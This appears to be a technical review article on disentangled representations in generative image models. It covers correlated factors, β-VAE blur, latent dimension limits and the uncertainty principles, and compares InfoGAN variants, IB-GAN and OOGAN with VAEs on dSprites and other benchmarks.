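The impossibility theorem compares solutions that fit the data equally well, but it does not determine which one a network will reach. Some networks may naturally reach a disentangled solution, so the theorem does not prove that GANs must be entangled. It shows that when a GAN is disentangled, the cause must be something other than the adversarial loss, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the optimiser.

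In one simple case, these don't help either. Suppose the first layer multiplies the code $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ with random Gaussian starting values, and plain gradient descent trains the generator. If we replace $z$ by $Rz$ and $W$ by $WR^\top$, where $R$ is a rotation, the layer's output stays the same. Every later update to $W$ then differs only by the same rotation. The rotated weights and codes were just as likely as the original ones, so training is equally likely to end with any rotation of the final generator, and its axes would match the factors only by coincidence. Common optimisers such as Adam break this symmetry because they scale the step for each weight separately, but this alone gives no reason to expect the axes to match the factors.

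The results about VAEs also have limits. Rolínek and colleagues optimised the noise levels and the local rotation directly, but a real network can change them only through shared weights that also affect everything else. Allen's equation holds at the optimal covariance, which training may only approximate. A diagonal covariance does not guarantee good axes in practice, since Locatello and colleagues found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of VAE method.

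The theory gives a reason for GANs' low disentanglement scores that does not involve a conflict with realism. In the rotation example, the entangled and disentangled generators have the same adversarial loss, so even a small extra preference for one could determine which is learned without making the images worse. Simon and colleagues argue that orthogonality could supply this preference in GANs and diffusion models, and cite a 2021 GAN method that already penalises overlapping columns. They describe enforcing orthogonality efficiently on high-dimensional data as an open problem.

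## Theoretical arguments on whether realism and separate factors conflict

In the rotation example, an object's colour and size were independent. Most factors in photographs are correlated, so a disentangled generator and an entangled one may no longer get the same adversarial loss. This correlation is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a conflict between realism and separate factors. Other arguments are based on the blurriness of β-VAE images, the limited length of latent codes and the geometry of encoders. Karras and colleagues argued instead that realism favours disentanglement. Some of these arguments apply to any generator, and others only to one training objective.

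### Correlated factors

Suppose a set of photographs varies in two factors, the animal (cow or camel) and the background (grass or sand). Each value occurs in half of the photographs, and 90% of them show either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A generator that has one independent latent variable per factor and gets the frequency of each value right must produce all four combinations equally often.

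| Combination | Real images | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Camel on sand | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Cow on sand | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Camel on grass | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.4. If a discriminator is given one image that is equally likely to be real or generated, its best strategy is to label the image real whenever the animal matches the background. It then correctly classifies 90% of the real images and 50% of the generated ones, or 70% overall, even if every cow and blade of grass looks perfect.

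Other frequencies do not solve the problem. If the real factors have the joint distribution $p$, with separate distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, and an independent model uses $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_1 q_2) = I(v_1; v_2) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \| q_1) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \| q_2)$$

The last two terms are zero when the model gets each factor's frequencies right. That leaves the mutual information between the factors, here 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, which is the lowest KL divergence any independent model can reach. A model that independently generates cows 67% of the time and grass 67% of the time would lower the total variation distance to about 0.34, but its KL divergence would be 0.71 bits.

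A generator with independent inputs can still match the data exactly if it mixes the factors. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be uniform between 0 and 1. The generator draws a cow if $u_1$ is below 0.5 and a camel otherwise, and it draws the usual background for that animal if $u_2$ is below 0.9. All four combinations of animal and background then have the right frequency, but raising $u_1$ past 0.5 changes both the animal and the background.

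Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version for continuous factors. They assume a fixed prior with independent latent variables, correlated true factors, and a smooth invertible map that turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. Under these assumptions, a model can match the data distribution only if its latent variables are entangled. This goes further than the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns independent factors, where some of the models that fit the data perfectly are disentangled. Träuble and colleagues had VAEs in mind, but the result also covers GANs, because the adversarial loss reaches its minimum only when the model's distribution matches the data distribution.

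They then used six methods to train 2,880 VAEs without labels on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which they had correlated one pair of factors. On Shapes3D, where the pair was object size and viewing angle, its average entanglement score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger. The median for the other pairs stayed near 0.09. In models trained on strongly correlated data, one latent variable typically changed size and angle together along the line of the correlation, and another changed both across that line. The score rose less on the other datasets, from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D.

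The codes still contained information about the two factors. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction after training, which cut the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17. When they instead trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, the models often reached perfect DCI disentanglement, even though the pairs preserved the correlation.

In the standard versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, every combination of factors is equally common, so a perfectly disentangled generator could also be perfectly realistic. Karras and colleagues remarked that such datasets hide the problem of correlated factors. Correlation therefore cannot explain InfoGAN's low scores on dSprites, though it could matter a great deal for photographs of faces.

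### Separate factors without independence

The conflict arises from a prior that makes the latent variables independent, which disentanglement does not need. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement through interventions. Under this definition, the factors behind an image must not cause one another, but they may share a common cause. For the animal photographs, that cause could be climate, since dry regions have both camels and sand. Seeing a cow in a photograph makes grass 90% likely. If we replace the animal in a photograph with a cow, the ground does not change, so the probability of grass stays at 50%. A latent traversal is an intervention of this kind, so it can change one factor at a time even when the factors are correlated in the data.

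StyleGAN's mapping network can provide both properties. In the example, it could compute the animal and the background from $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the rule above, and pass them to the rest of the generator as two separate inputs. The images would have exactly the right distribution, and the intermediate space would be fully disentangled, so correlated factors create no conflict in principle between realism and separate controls. However, we can no longer expect a realistic mix of images if we draw the intermediate variables independently. We have to draw from the prior and use the mapping network to compute them.

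Combinations of factors that never occur in the training set are harder to generate realistically than rare ones. If the training set has no long-haired men, the discriminator receives no real images of them, and the adversarial loss does not reward the generator for drawing them well. Karras and colleagues warned that W space may contain regions that the mapping network never reaches and the generator renders badly.

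Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, introduced a training method that requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, even if some, such as a cow on sand, are rare. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) uses a causal definition to prove that disentangled variables must meet this requirement even when they share an unobserved cause, provided that the cause does not rule out any of their values. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) gives further theoretical support for the requirement, and the theorem by Simon and colleagues uses a similar condition.

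To enforce the requirement, Roth and colleagues compare two latent variables at a time across a batch of codes. They form every combination of the two variables' values in the batch, find the combination farthest from its nearest actual code, and penalise that distance. Adding the penalty to β-VAE raised median DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D from 0.71 to 0.91 without correlations, and from 0.38 to 0.64 when one factor was correlated with all the others. On dSprites with one strongly correlated pair, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.20. All the models were autoencoders, so we cannot infer from these results how well the penalty would work in a GAN.

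Sometimes one factor causes another. Shen and Liu (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, found that models with independent priors failed to disentangle causally related factors even with labels. They replaced the prior with a learned causal model and trained it together with a generator and an encoder, using an adversarial method, labels and knowledge of the causal structure. Adversarial training is therefore compatible with a prior in which factors depend on each other. The theory in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also moves away from statistical independence and characterises factors by how they act on the data.

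### Blur in β-VAE

The blurry images of β-VAE look like direct evidence of a trade-off. But of the two parts of the KL penalty, mutual information and the distance of the codes from the prior, Kim and Mnih blamed only the first for the blur. A linear model with Gaussian data shows how a large β discards detail. Suppose that leaving a feature out of the code causes a squared pixel error of $v$, and that the decoder assumes pixel noise with variance $s^2$. If the code stores $R$ nats of information about the feature, the error falls to $v e^{-2R}$ at best. Training therefore minimises

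$$\frac{v\, e^{-2R}}{2s^2} + \beta R$$

At the minimum, the remaining error is $\beta s^2$. If $v$ is smaller than that, the best choice is $R = 0$, so the code leaves the feature out and the decoder draws the feature's average.

Let $s^2 = 1$, with $v = 100$ for position and $v = 3$ for skin texture. With β = 1, the code stores both, each with an error of 1. With β = 4, the position error grows to 4, and the texture disappears from the code because 3 is less than 4. The codes follow the prior exactly in both cases, so the second part of the penalty is always zero. The larger β makes the image worse without making the latent variables more independent.

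The blur is thus a defect of this objective. Kim and Mnih argued that an extra penalty on mutual information might be neither necessary nor desirable, since InfoGAN rewards a similar quantity. Some limit on information may still be useful. Kim and Mnih mention autoencoders by Makhzani and Frey that dropped the mutual information term but needed noise on the encoder's inputs. The mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues found in VAEs also relies on noisy codes. An orthogonality penalty can also align the axes. Simon and colleagues trained flows with this penalty and no mutual information term, and the flows recovered the factors, although the data were much simpler than photographs.

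### Too few latent variables

Even without the β penalty, a code with ten or twenty numbers cannot describe every hair on a head. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020) observed in *High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation* that VAEs tend to keep the factors that explain the most data, such as viewing angle, scale and lighting, and leave out fine texture and a face's identity. The usual VAE decoder adds to the problem because it treats pixels as independent given the code, so it cannot render complex patterns that the code does not specify.

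The limit also applies to GANs, despite their sharper decoders. Feng, Zhao and Zha (2020) analysed it in *Understanding Noise Injection in GANs* using the rank of the generator's Jacobian, which is the number of independent directions in which the image can change. The rank cannot exceed the number of latent variables, and later layers can lower it but never raise it. StyleGAN has 512 latent variables for a 1024×1024 colour image, which has more than three million pixel values. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but hair, freckles and wrinkles alone may vary in more than 512 ways.

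If the rank is lower than the dimension of the real data, their theorem says that either the generator's derivatives grow without limit or the generated distribution stays at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least $\frac{1}{2}\log 2 \approx 0.35$ from the real one. They call this the adversarial dimension trap, because the discriminator keeps pushing the generator towards a dimension it cannot reach.

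Extra inputs can resolve this conflict by supplying the missing variation. StyleGAN adds fresh random noise to every layer, and ID-GAN, the hybrid model by Lee and colleagues, adds 256 unstructured variables to 20 disentangled ones. A short disentangled code can then coexist with realistic texture, as long as the extra inputs don't change the named factors. Karras and colleagues argued that StyleGAN's noise should not change them because it varies independently from pixel to pixel. A generator that used this noise to control pose would produce inconsistencies across the image, which the discriminator would penalise. No similar penalty discourages a generator from using an ordinary noise vector to control pose.

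The shortage of latent variables therefore limits a generator only when the disentangled code is its sole input. The shortage does not arise on dSprites, where five numbers fully determine each image.

### The uncertainty principles for GANs with encoders

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Principles of Encoding GANs*, made the most explicit theoretical claim of a trade-off between realism and disentanglement. They consider an ideal generator $g$, which turns the prior into the exact data distribution, and an ideal encoder $e$, which inverts it. Trained networks have to approximate both. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of some unknown dimension $n$, that the networks are continuous and differentiable except at the joins between pieces, and that all the distributions have densities. The crucial further assumption is that the latent dimension $d$ differs from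 $n$. Feng and colleagues consider this safe because engineers choose $d$ without knowing $n$. They prove three results:

1. **Continuity.** The ideal encoder and generator cannot both be continuous, and one of them has a break in every neighbourhood. Suppose a line segment could correspond continuously to a square in both directions. Removing the segment's midpoint leaves two pieces, while removing the matching point from the square leaves one, and a continuous encoder cannot map one connected piece onto two.

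2. **Approximation.** Continuous networks cannot match both ideals closely. A continuous function that tries to follow a jump must miss by at least half the jump on one side, so the worst-case errors of encoder and generator have a positive minimum sum. If $d < n$, the generated images also stay at a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least $\frac{1}{2}\log 2$ from the data. If $d > n$, the same bound applies to the distance between the encoder's codes and the prior.

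3. **Stability.** If $d < n$ and both spaces are bounded, a more accurate generator needs steeper gradients:

$$W_1 \cdot \Big(\sup_z \lVert \nabla G(z) \rVert + 1\Big)^{\frac{n}{n-d}} \;\ge\; \Gamma > 0$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. The constant $\Gamma$ depends on the data and the prior. As $W_1$ goes to zero, the largest gradient must go to infinity.

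If a generator turns one latent variable into points in a unit square, its output is a curve, which can come close to every point only by folding back and forth. A curve of length 10 has folds about 0.1 apart, so the average point in the square is about 0.025 away from it. Reducing this distance to 0.0025 takes a curve of length 100, and the output then changes ten times as fast with the latent variable. Feng and colleagues saw the same folding in small trained networks. The more often they updated the discriminator, the more tightly the curve folded and the steeper the gradients became.

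To connect this result to disentanglement, they used perceptual path length, a StyleGAN measure of how much an image changes when its latent code changes slightly. A network fitted to human similarity ratings measures the change in the image. A lower FID suggests a smaller Wasserstein distance, which would require steeper gradients and so a longer path. They pointed to StyleGAN's training curves, in which FID kept falling while path length slowly rose.

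The theorem bounds the largest gradient, but path length is an average, so a few steep regions may hardly affect it. A bigger problem is that path length does not measure whether the latent variables match the factors. The generator $G'$ with rotated inputs has the same path length as the disentangled $G$, because a rotation preserves both the prior and the length of every step. The theorem's bound is also the same for both. The theorem describes a conflict between accuracy and smoothness for generators with too few inputs, and gives no reason to prefer mixed factors to separate ones.

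The results also cannot explain why GANs scored below VAEs, because they hold for any continuous, deterministic network, whether trained adversarially or by variational methods. Feng and colleagues note that the second result does not apply to networks with random outputs, and random noise inputs also remedy a shortage of latent variables.

Experiments with StyleGAN2 showed that even smoothness need not reduce realism. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, penalised generators in which equal steps in W space changed the image by unequal amounts. On faces, path length fell from 158 to 123 and FID barely moved, from 4.38 to 4.34. On cars, path length fell from 982 to 651, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. After they changed the architecture and enlarged the networks, FID on cars improved to 2.32 and path length fell further, to 416,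 so the trade-off on cars came partly from the network's design and size.

### Does realism favour disentanglement?

StyleGAN's mapping network can shape W space in any way that makes images easier to generate, and Karras and colleagues argued that this should lead to disentanglement. In the cow and camel example, a generator that receives $u_1$ and $u_2$ directly has to combine them to determine whether to draw grass. If it receives the animal and the background separately, the layers that draw the ground need only one of the inputs, which leaves more capacity for details that fool the discriminator. Consistent with this argument, Karras and colleagues found that deeper mapping networks improved both FID and the separation of attributes in W space.

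The argument explains why W space should become straighter, but not why its axes should match the factors. Each layer of the generator first multiplies the W code by a learned matrix. If we mix the W variables with any invertible matrix, these learned matrices can undo the mixing, so the generator's task is equally easy with or without it. Realism could therefore favour a space in which each factor has its own straight direction but each latent variable still mixes several factors. Such a model would fit Karras and colleagues' description of disentanglement, in which each factor has a linear subspace, but could score poorly on MIG or DCI disentanglement.

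The rise in path length late in training is also evidence against the idea that training steadily favours disentanglement. Karras and colleagues took it as a sign that improving FID made the code more entangled, and left open whether this was avoidable. In the StyleGAN2 work, they found that images from regions with short path lengths tended to look better, even when FID did not reflect the difference. On cat photographs, the original StyleGAN and a StyleGAN2 snapshot both had an FID of 8.53, but their path lengths were 924 and 387.

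"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" (Karras et al., 2020) offers a hypothesis based on how training proceeds. Because the discriminator penalizes broken images, the generator can improve fastest by stretching the parts of latent space that give good images and squeezing the bad ones into small regions where the image changes rapidly. This raises average quality immediately, but the distortions accumulate and later harm both training and the final images. If the hypothesis is right, adversarial training works against a well-ordered latent space because of how the generator learns to make realistic images, not because realism requires the distortion.

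## Benchmark experiments: GANs trained to disentangle from scratch

In 2018, GANs appeared to disentangle much less well than VAEs. On dSprites, the published scores on the FactorVAE metric were 0.59 for InfoGAN and 0.82 for FactorVAE itself, where random guessing gives 0.2. Neither correlated factors nor a shortage of latent variables can explain this gap. The training method remained a possible cause, and over the next few years several groups changed it to see how well a GAN could disentangle.

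For their 2018 comparison, Kim and Mnih trained InfoWGAN-GP, a version of InfoGAN that replaces the usual adversarial loss with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance and limits the discriminator's gradients, which makes training more stable. Their model had four continuous latent variables for the continuous factors and a three-valued one for shape. They tried eleven weights for the mutual information reward, six different numbers of noise variables and several learning rates, with ten random seeds per setting. They called the scores "disappointingly low". Their best run separated only scale and put information about position into the three-valued variable meant for shape. Some latent codes produced blank images.

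Replacing the three-valued variable with a fifth continuous one did not help, and neither did using a larger network. Kim and Mnih suspected that InfoGAN was sensitive to the design of its networks, which they had not tuned extensively. They argued that such sensitivity would itself be a weakness, because VAEs worked with many designs.

### A better-trained InfoGAN

Lin and colleagues started from Kim and Mnih's networks but went back to the standard GAN loss and used five continuous latent variables. They added spectral normalization, which rescales the discriminator's weights so that its output cannot change too sharply with its input. They set the learning rates to 0.001 for the generator and 0.002 for the discriminator, which is 20 times the highest discriminator rate Kim and Mnih had tried.

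None of these changes rewards a generator for separating factors, but the mean FactorVAE score over 50 runs still rose to 0.82, the same as the published score of the FactorVAE method. Lin and colleagues made the changes together, so we don't know which mattered most, but the low 2018 score was clearly not a limit of adversarial training.

The retrained InfoGAN still lagged on other scores. Its DCI disentanglement was 0.60 and its MIG 0.22, while a FactorVAE with a strong total correlation penalty reached 0.74 and 0.43. The scores can disagree when a second latent variable also carries some information about a factor, which lowers MIG but may not change the votes used to compute the FactorVAE score.

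### The contrastive regularizer

Lin and colleagues then added a term that does reward separate effects. Their method, InfoGAN-CR, turns the idea of a latent traversal into a guessing game:

1. The program picks one of the $k$ latent variables at random, say the third, and draws a value for it.
2. It draws two latent codes that share this value but have independent random values for the other variables. The generator makes an image from each code.
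3. A new network $H$ receives both images and outputs a probability for each latent variable being the shared one.
4. Training adjusts both $H$ and the generator to make the guess more accurate.

If the third variable controls scale, the two images show shapes of the same size, and $H$ can learn to answer "third" whenever the sizes match. If every variable changes size and position together, no single visible property stays fixed and the guess is harder. The full objective adds this game to InfoGAN's:

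$$\min_{G,H,Q} \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(G,D) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}(G,Q) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log H_i(x, x')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ is the reward for codes that $Q$ can recover, and $H_i(x,x')$ is the probability that $H$ assigns to $i$, the variable the two images share.

Lin and colleagues proved that with the best possible $H$, the expectation equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the $k$ distributions of image pairs, minus $\log k$. With five latent variables, the expectation is therefore −1.61 if the distribution of pairs is the same whichever variable they share, and 0 if $H$ can always identify the shared variable.

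In theory, even this term does not fix the axes. Suppose that images reveal the latent code exactly and that the generator mixes the factors by rotating its input. An unlimited $H$ could recover both codes and compare them to find the shared entry, so the mixed generator would also reach the maximum of 0. Any preference for separate factors must come from the limits of a real network, which probably learns to detect one unchanged property more easily than an unchanged combination of several.

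The contrastive term improved disentanglement on dSprites. Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary InfoGAN for 288,000 batches, then switched on the term for the last 34,560, about 11% of the training. Over 50 runs, the mean FactorVAE score was 0.88, compared with 0.82 without the term. DCI disentanglement rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and MIG from 0.22 to 0.37. In a separate test with ten trials, they continued training the same models with and without the term, and the score jumped only with the term, so the extra training time cannot explain the gain.

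The method of sampling pairs also mattered. Lin and colleagues compared four versions on MNIST, with eight runs each, and judged by eye whether digit, rotation and width had separate codes. When the two images in a pair shared one code and all the unstructured noise, all eight runs succeeded. When they shared the noise and all codes except one, five runs succeeded. With fresh noise for each image, these counts fell to six and two, respectively.

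Lin and colleagues could also make the game easier at the start of training. Latent variables range from −1 to 1, and requiring all the unshared ones to differ by at least 1.9 makes the shared one stand out. In one experiment on dSprites, they dropped this requirement after 120,000 batches and got higher scores than when they kept it throughout or never used it.

Another test of the method used 200,000 computer-generated images of teapots, which varied in three colour channels and two angles. The results were less clear. InfoGAN-CR had the highest mean FactorVAE score, 0.82, against 0.79 for FactorVAE and 0.76 for the retrained InfoGAN, but no method scored highest on every metric.

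### Random seeds and the choice of a model

These averages hide large differences between runs. Locatello and colleagues measured such differences for VAEs by training six methods at six regularization strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 models with the same network design. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good ones.

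The study included no GANs, but GAN training is at least as unstable. Lin and colleagues first reported mean scores of 0.83 for the retrained InfoGAN and 0.90 for InfoGAN-CR, from 12 runs. When they ran the same code 50 more times, the means fell to 0.82 and 0.88. A few runs had gone badly wrong during the InfoGAN phase, and adding the contrastive term did not fix them. The 0.06 gain from the contrastive term is still several times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

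Telling good runs from bad ones is harder for a user with unlabelled photographs. Locatello and colleagues found that quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error and total correlation, did not reliably predict disentanglement. They also took the settings that scored best in one test and compared them with a randomly selected model in another. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the dataset and the score changed.

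Lin and colleagues proposed ModelCentrality, a method for choosing among trained models. It assumes that well-disentangled models resemble one another because they have all found roughly the same factors, while entangled models can each mix the factors differently. To compare models A and B, the method generates images with B, passes them through A's encoder and computes the FactorVAE score as if B's latent variables were the true factors. It then swaps the roles and averages the two scores to get the similarity between the models. It selects the model with the highest average similarity to all the others. For example, if the similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C and 0.5 between B and C, the averages are 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.45 for C, so the method selects B.

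Lin and colleagues applied this to 76 InfoGAN-CR models with nine combinations of settings and to 40 FactorVAE models with four. The table lists the dSprites scores they compiled or measured.

| Model | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, earlier published scores | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, retrained | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
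| FactorVAE, strongest penalty | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| InfoGAN-CR, chosen by ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| FactorVAE, chosen by ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The 0.92 is the score of a selected model and the 0.88 is an average over runs, so the difference comes from selection, not from a better training method. In a fair comparison, with FactorVAE models selected the same way, the GAN scored higher on all three metrics. On the teapots, the InfoGAN-CR model selected by ModelCentrality had a perfect FactorVAE score of 1.00 and a MIG of 0.53.

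UDR, an older label-free method, also compares models with one another, but by predicting one model's latent variables from another's. Its two versions chose InfoGAN-CR models that scored 0.86 and 0.84 on dSprites. ModelCentrality worked less well for FactorVAE, where it chose a model with a lower MIG than the average run with the strongest penalty. It could also fail if most models in a pool made the same mistake, since the most typical model would then share it.

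### Ablations and image quality

Total correlation penalties had worked well in VAEs, so Lin and colleagues added one to InfoGAN-CR, but the FactorVAE disentanglement score went down. They also added InfoGAN-CR's contrastive term to FactorVAE, where it made no visible difference. They concluded that GANs and VAEs need different techniques, though the evidence is thin. The first test compared four runs with the penalty to ten without it, and the second used only two runs.

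The GAN result is plausible because a GAN already draws its latent variables independently, so such a penalty has little to correct. Across InfoGAN-CR models with different settings, those with more statistical dependence between latent codes even tended to score higher on disentanglement.

The contrastive term could not replace InfoGAN's reward. Without that reward, training led to severe mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of image. Showing the discriminator two images at a time reduced the collapse, but disentanglement was still worse than with the full method. A 2018 method that used a similar pairing without InfoGAN's reward had scored only 0.39. Lin and colleagues named sensitivity to the reward's weight as a weakness of both InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR. In the total correlation experiment, they set the weight to 0.7 instead of 0.05, and InfoGAN-CR did worse than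 FactorVAE.

To look for a trade-off with image quality, they varied the contrastive weight α from 0 to 8 and passed the generated images to a classifier trained on the dataset. They recorded the classifier's confidence, as a sign of clear images, and how closely the mix of classes matched the dataset's, as a sign of variety. Raising α improved disentanglement up to a point and made both measures of quality worse, though quality hardly changed between 0 and 1. A weak contrastive term therefore seems to do little harm to image quality, while a strong one competes with the adversarial loss in training the generator.

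### Full rotations and polar coordinates

Every method that Lin and colleagues tried failed to recover some factors. The usual teapot images never show the underside of the pot, and models trained on them recover two familiar angles of rotation. When the training set includes all orientations, rotations about the three fixed axes no longer have independent effects, because the result depends on their order. Other coordinates avoid this problem. For example, two angles can describe where the teapot's own axis points, and a third can describe how far the pot has turned around it. But these coordinates require a reference direction, and many choices are equally good.

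InfoGAN-CR nevertheless found roughly the same coordinates in several trials, with the vertical as its reference. Lin and colleagues suspected the lighting, because the program that drew the teapots always placed the lamp overhead. When they retrained the model with a random light direction for each image, it no longer found any clear set of factors. FactorVAE also failed on these images at several penalty strengths. The overhead lamp had supplied, through the data, the kind of inductive bias that the impossibility theorem requires.

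The second test used a white disc on a black background, placed at one of 27 distances from the centre and one of 40 angles. FactorVAE, InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR each had two latent variables, one for distance and one for angle, but all three models mixed the two factors. Angle is again awkward to represent with a single latent variable, and at the centre it has no effect on the image. FactorVAE failed in the same way as the two GANs, so adversarial training cannot be the main reason for the failure.

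### IB-GAN: a limit on information

*IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the low scores to the lack of any limit on how the generator uses its latent code. InfoGAN rewards information in the code but, unlike a β-VAE, never penalizes it. The paper appeared at AAAI in 2021 and as a preprint in October 2025, so its results belong to the earlier period.

They took the remedy from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning representations that keep what is useful for a task and discard the rest. It suggests adding to InfoGAN's reward an upper limit on the mutual information between input and image. A direct limit would need a model of how images are distributed, and a poor model could damage the generated images. IB-GAN instead places the limit inside the generator, in four steps:

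1. The program draws an input $z$ from the prior, with 16 numbers on dSprites.
2. A small encoder turns $z$ into a mean and a standard deviation for each of ten new latent variables, and the program draws their values $r$ at random from these distributions.
3. The generator makes the image $x$ from $r$ alone.
4. A reconstruction network estimates $z$ from the image, as $Q$ does in InfoGAN.

Since the generator receives only $r$, the image cannot contain more information about $z$ than $r$ does. This gives

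$$I(z; x) \;\le\; I(z; r) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(r|z) \,\|\, m(r)\big)\big]$$

where $e(r|z)$ is the encoder's distribution and $m(r)$ is a standard normal. Apart from the discriminator's part of the game, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z|x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(r|z) \,\|\, m(r)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is the reconstruction network. The last term has the same form as the KL penalty in a VAE, but here a variable in $r$ has to earn its cost by making $z$ easier to recover.

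Jeon and colleagues attribute the disentanglement to $m(r)$, which treats the variables as independent. But $m(r)$ is a standard normal, which cannot determine the axes by itself. The encoder's separate standard deviations might help, as they do in VAEs, although IB-GAN reconstructs the input $z$ and not the image.

With β = 0, the penalty disappears, the method works much like InfoGAN, and disentanglement is relatively low. With β = 1, the penalty is so strong that $r$ carries almost no information about $z$, and the model behaves like a plain GAN. The best scores on dSprites came from values between 0.071 and 0.212. With β = 0.212, the variables in $r$ began to carry information one after another during training. Five of them ended up encoding rotation, shape, scale and the two position coordinates, and the other five stayed nearly unused.

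The table gives IB-GAN's mean FactorVAE scores over ten seeds, and the other models' scores. Color-dSprites adds colour to dSprites as a sixth factor. The FID columns use CelebA and 3D Chairs, a set of 86,366 images of chair models.

| Model | dSprites score | Color-dSprites score | CelebA FID | 3D Chairs FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.40 | 0.35 | 8.4 | 27.9 |
| InfoGAN | 0.61 | 0.55 | 9.3 | 25.6 |
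| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7.4 | 25.5 |
| VAE | 0.61 | 0.59 | 129.7 | 56.2 |
| β-VAE | 0.69 | 0.74 | 131.0 | 91.3 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 | 0.82 | 109.7 | 44.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.79 | 0.80 | 125.0 | 57.3 |

The 0.01 difference between IB-GAN and FactorVAE on dSprites means little, since both scores have a standard deviation of 0.07. If IB-GAN's scores are normally distributed, the best of ten seeds would score about 0.91 on average. A paper that reported only its best run could claim a large lead for the same method.

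IB-GAN had a far better FID than the VAEs on CelebA. The VAEs' decoders had the same design as IB-GAN's generator, so the gap came from the training objective and not from the size of the network. IB-GAN also scored slightly better than a plain GAN, which suggests that the limit on information did not harm the images. Its generator's only input was 15 latent variables, with no additional noise. FID showed no sign that such a short code limited realism at 64×64 pixels, although it can in principle.

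Still, Jeon and colleagues never measured disentanglement and realism on the same images. They computed disentanglement scores on drawn shapes and FID on faces and chairs, with different values of β. For the faces and chairs, the evidence of disentanglement is a set of latent traversals, in which changing a single variable altered a property such as viewing angle, skin tone, gender or the style of a chair's legs.

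Their diagnosis, that InfoGAN lacks a limit on information, cannot be the main explanation for its low FactorVAE score. InfoGAN scored 0.61 in their comparison, but the version that Lin and colleagues retrained reached 0.82, also without a limit. The missing limit may matter more for DCI disentanglement, where Lin and colleagues list 0.67 for IB-GAN and 0.60 for their retrained InfoGAN, though the two figures come from different experiments.

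### One-hot codes and predictable changes

Two other methods from 2020 also gave the latent axes a special role during training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced one of them, OOGAN, in *Disentangling GAN with One-Hot Sampling and Orthogonal Regularization*. It alternates between random codes and one-hot codes, in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. When the code is one-hot, the network that reads the image has to identify the active entry, so the generator learns to give each entry a recognisable effect. A VAE cannot easily do this because its codes come from an encoder, whereas a GAN can draw its codes from any distribution.

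OOGAN also changes the generator, which builds the image from the structured code and adds unstructured noise only at later layers, so that the noise cannot override the code. Liu and colleagues had seen an InfoGAN start to learn a variable for glasses on CelebA and then lose it, which they attributed to a conflict between the noise and the code. An additional penalty encourages the filters of the reading network to differ from one another.

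On dSprites, OOGAN reached a FactorVAE score of 0.81. For faces, Liu and colleagues devised their own measure, the average difference between images made by turning up one latent variable and images made by turning up another. The full OOGAN scored 2.77 and InfoGAN 2.39. Removing the one-hot codes lowered OOGAN's score to 2.44, while removing either of the other two changes left it at 2.65 or above, so most of the gain came from the codes. But any visible difference between the effects of two variables raises the score, even if each variable changes several factors at once. Liu and colleagues warned that the measure cannot capture disentanglement alone.

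OOGAN also had lower total correlation than InfoGAN. InfoGAN-CR showed the opposite pattern, where more dependence between the codes went with better disentanglement. Total correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a GAN has separated the factors.

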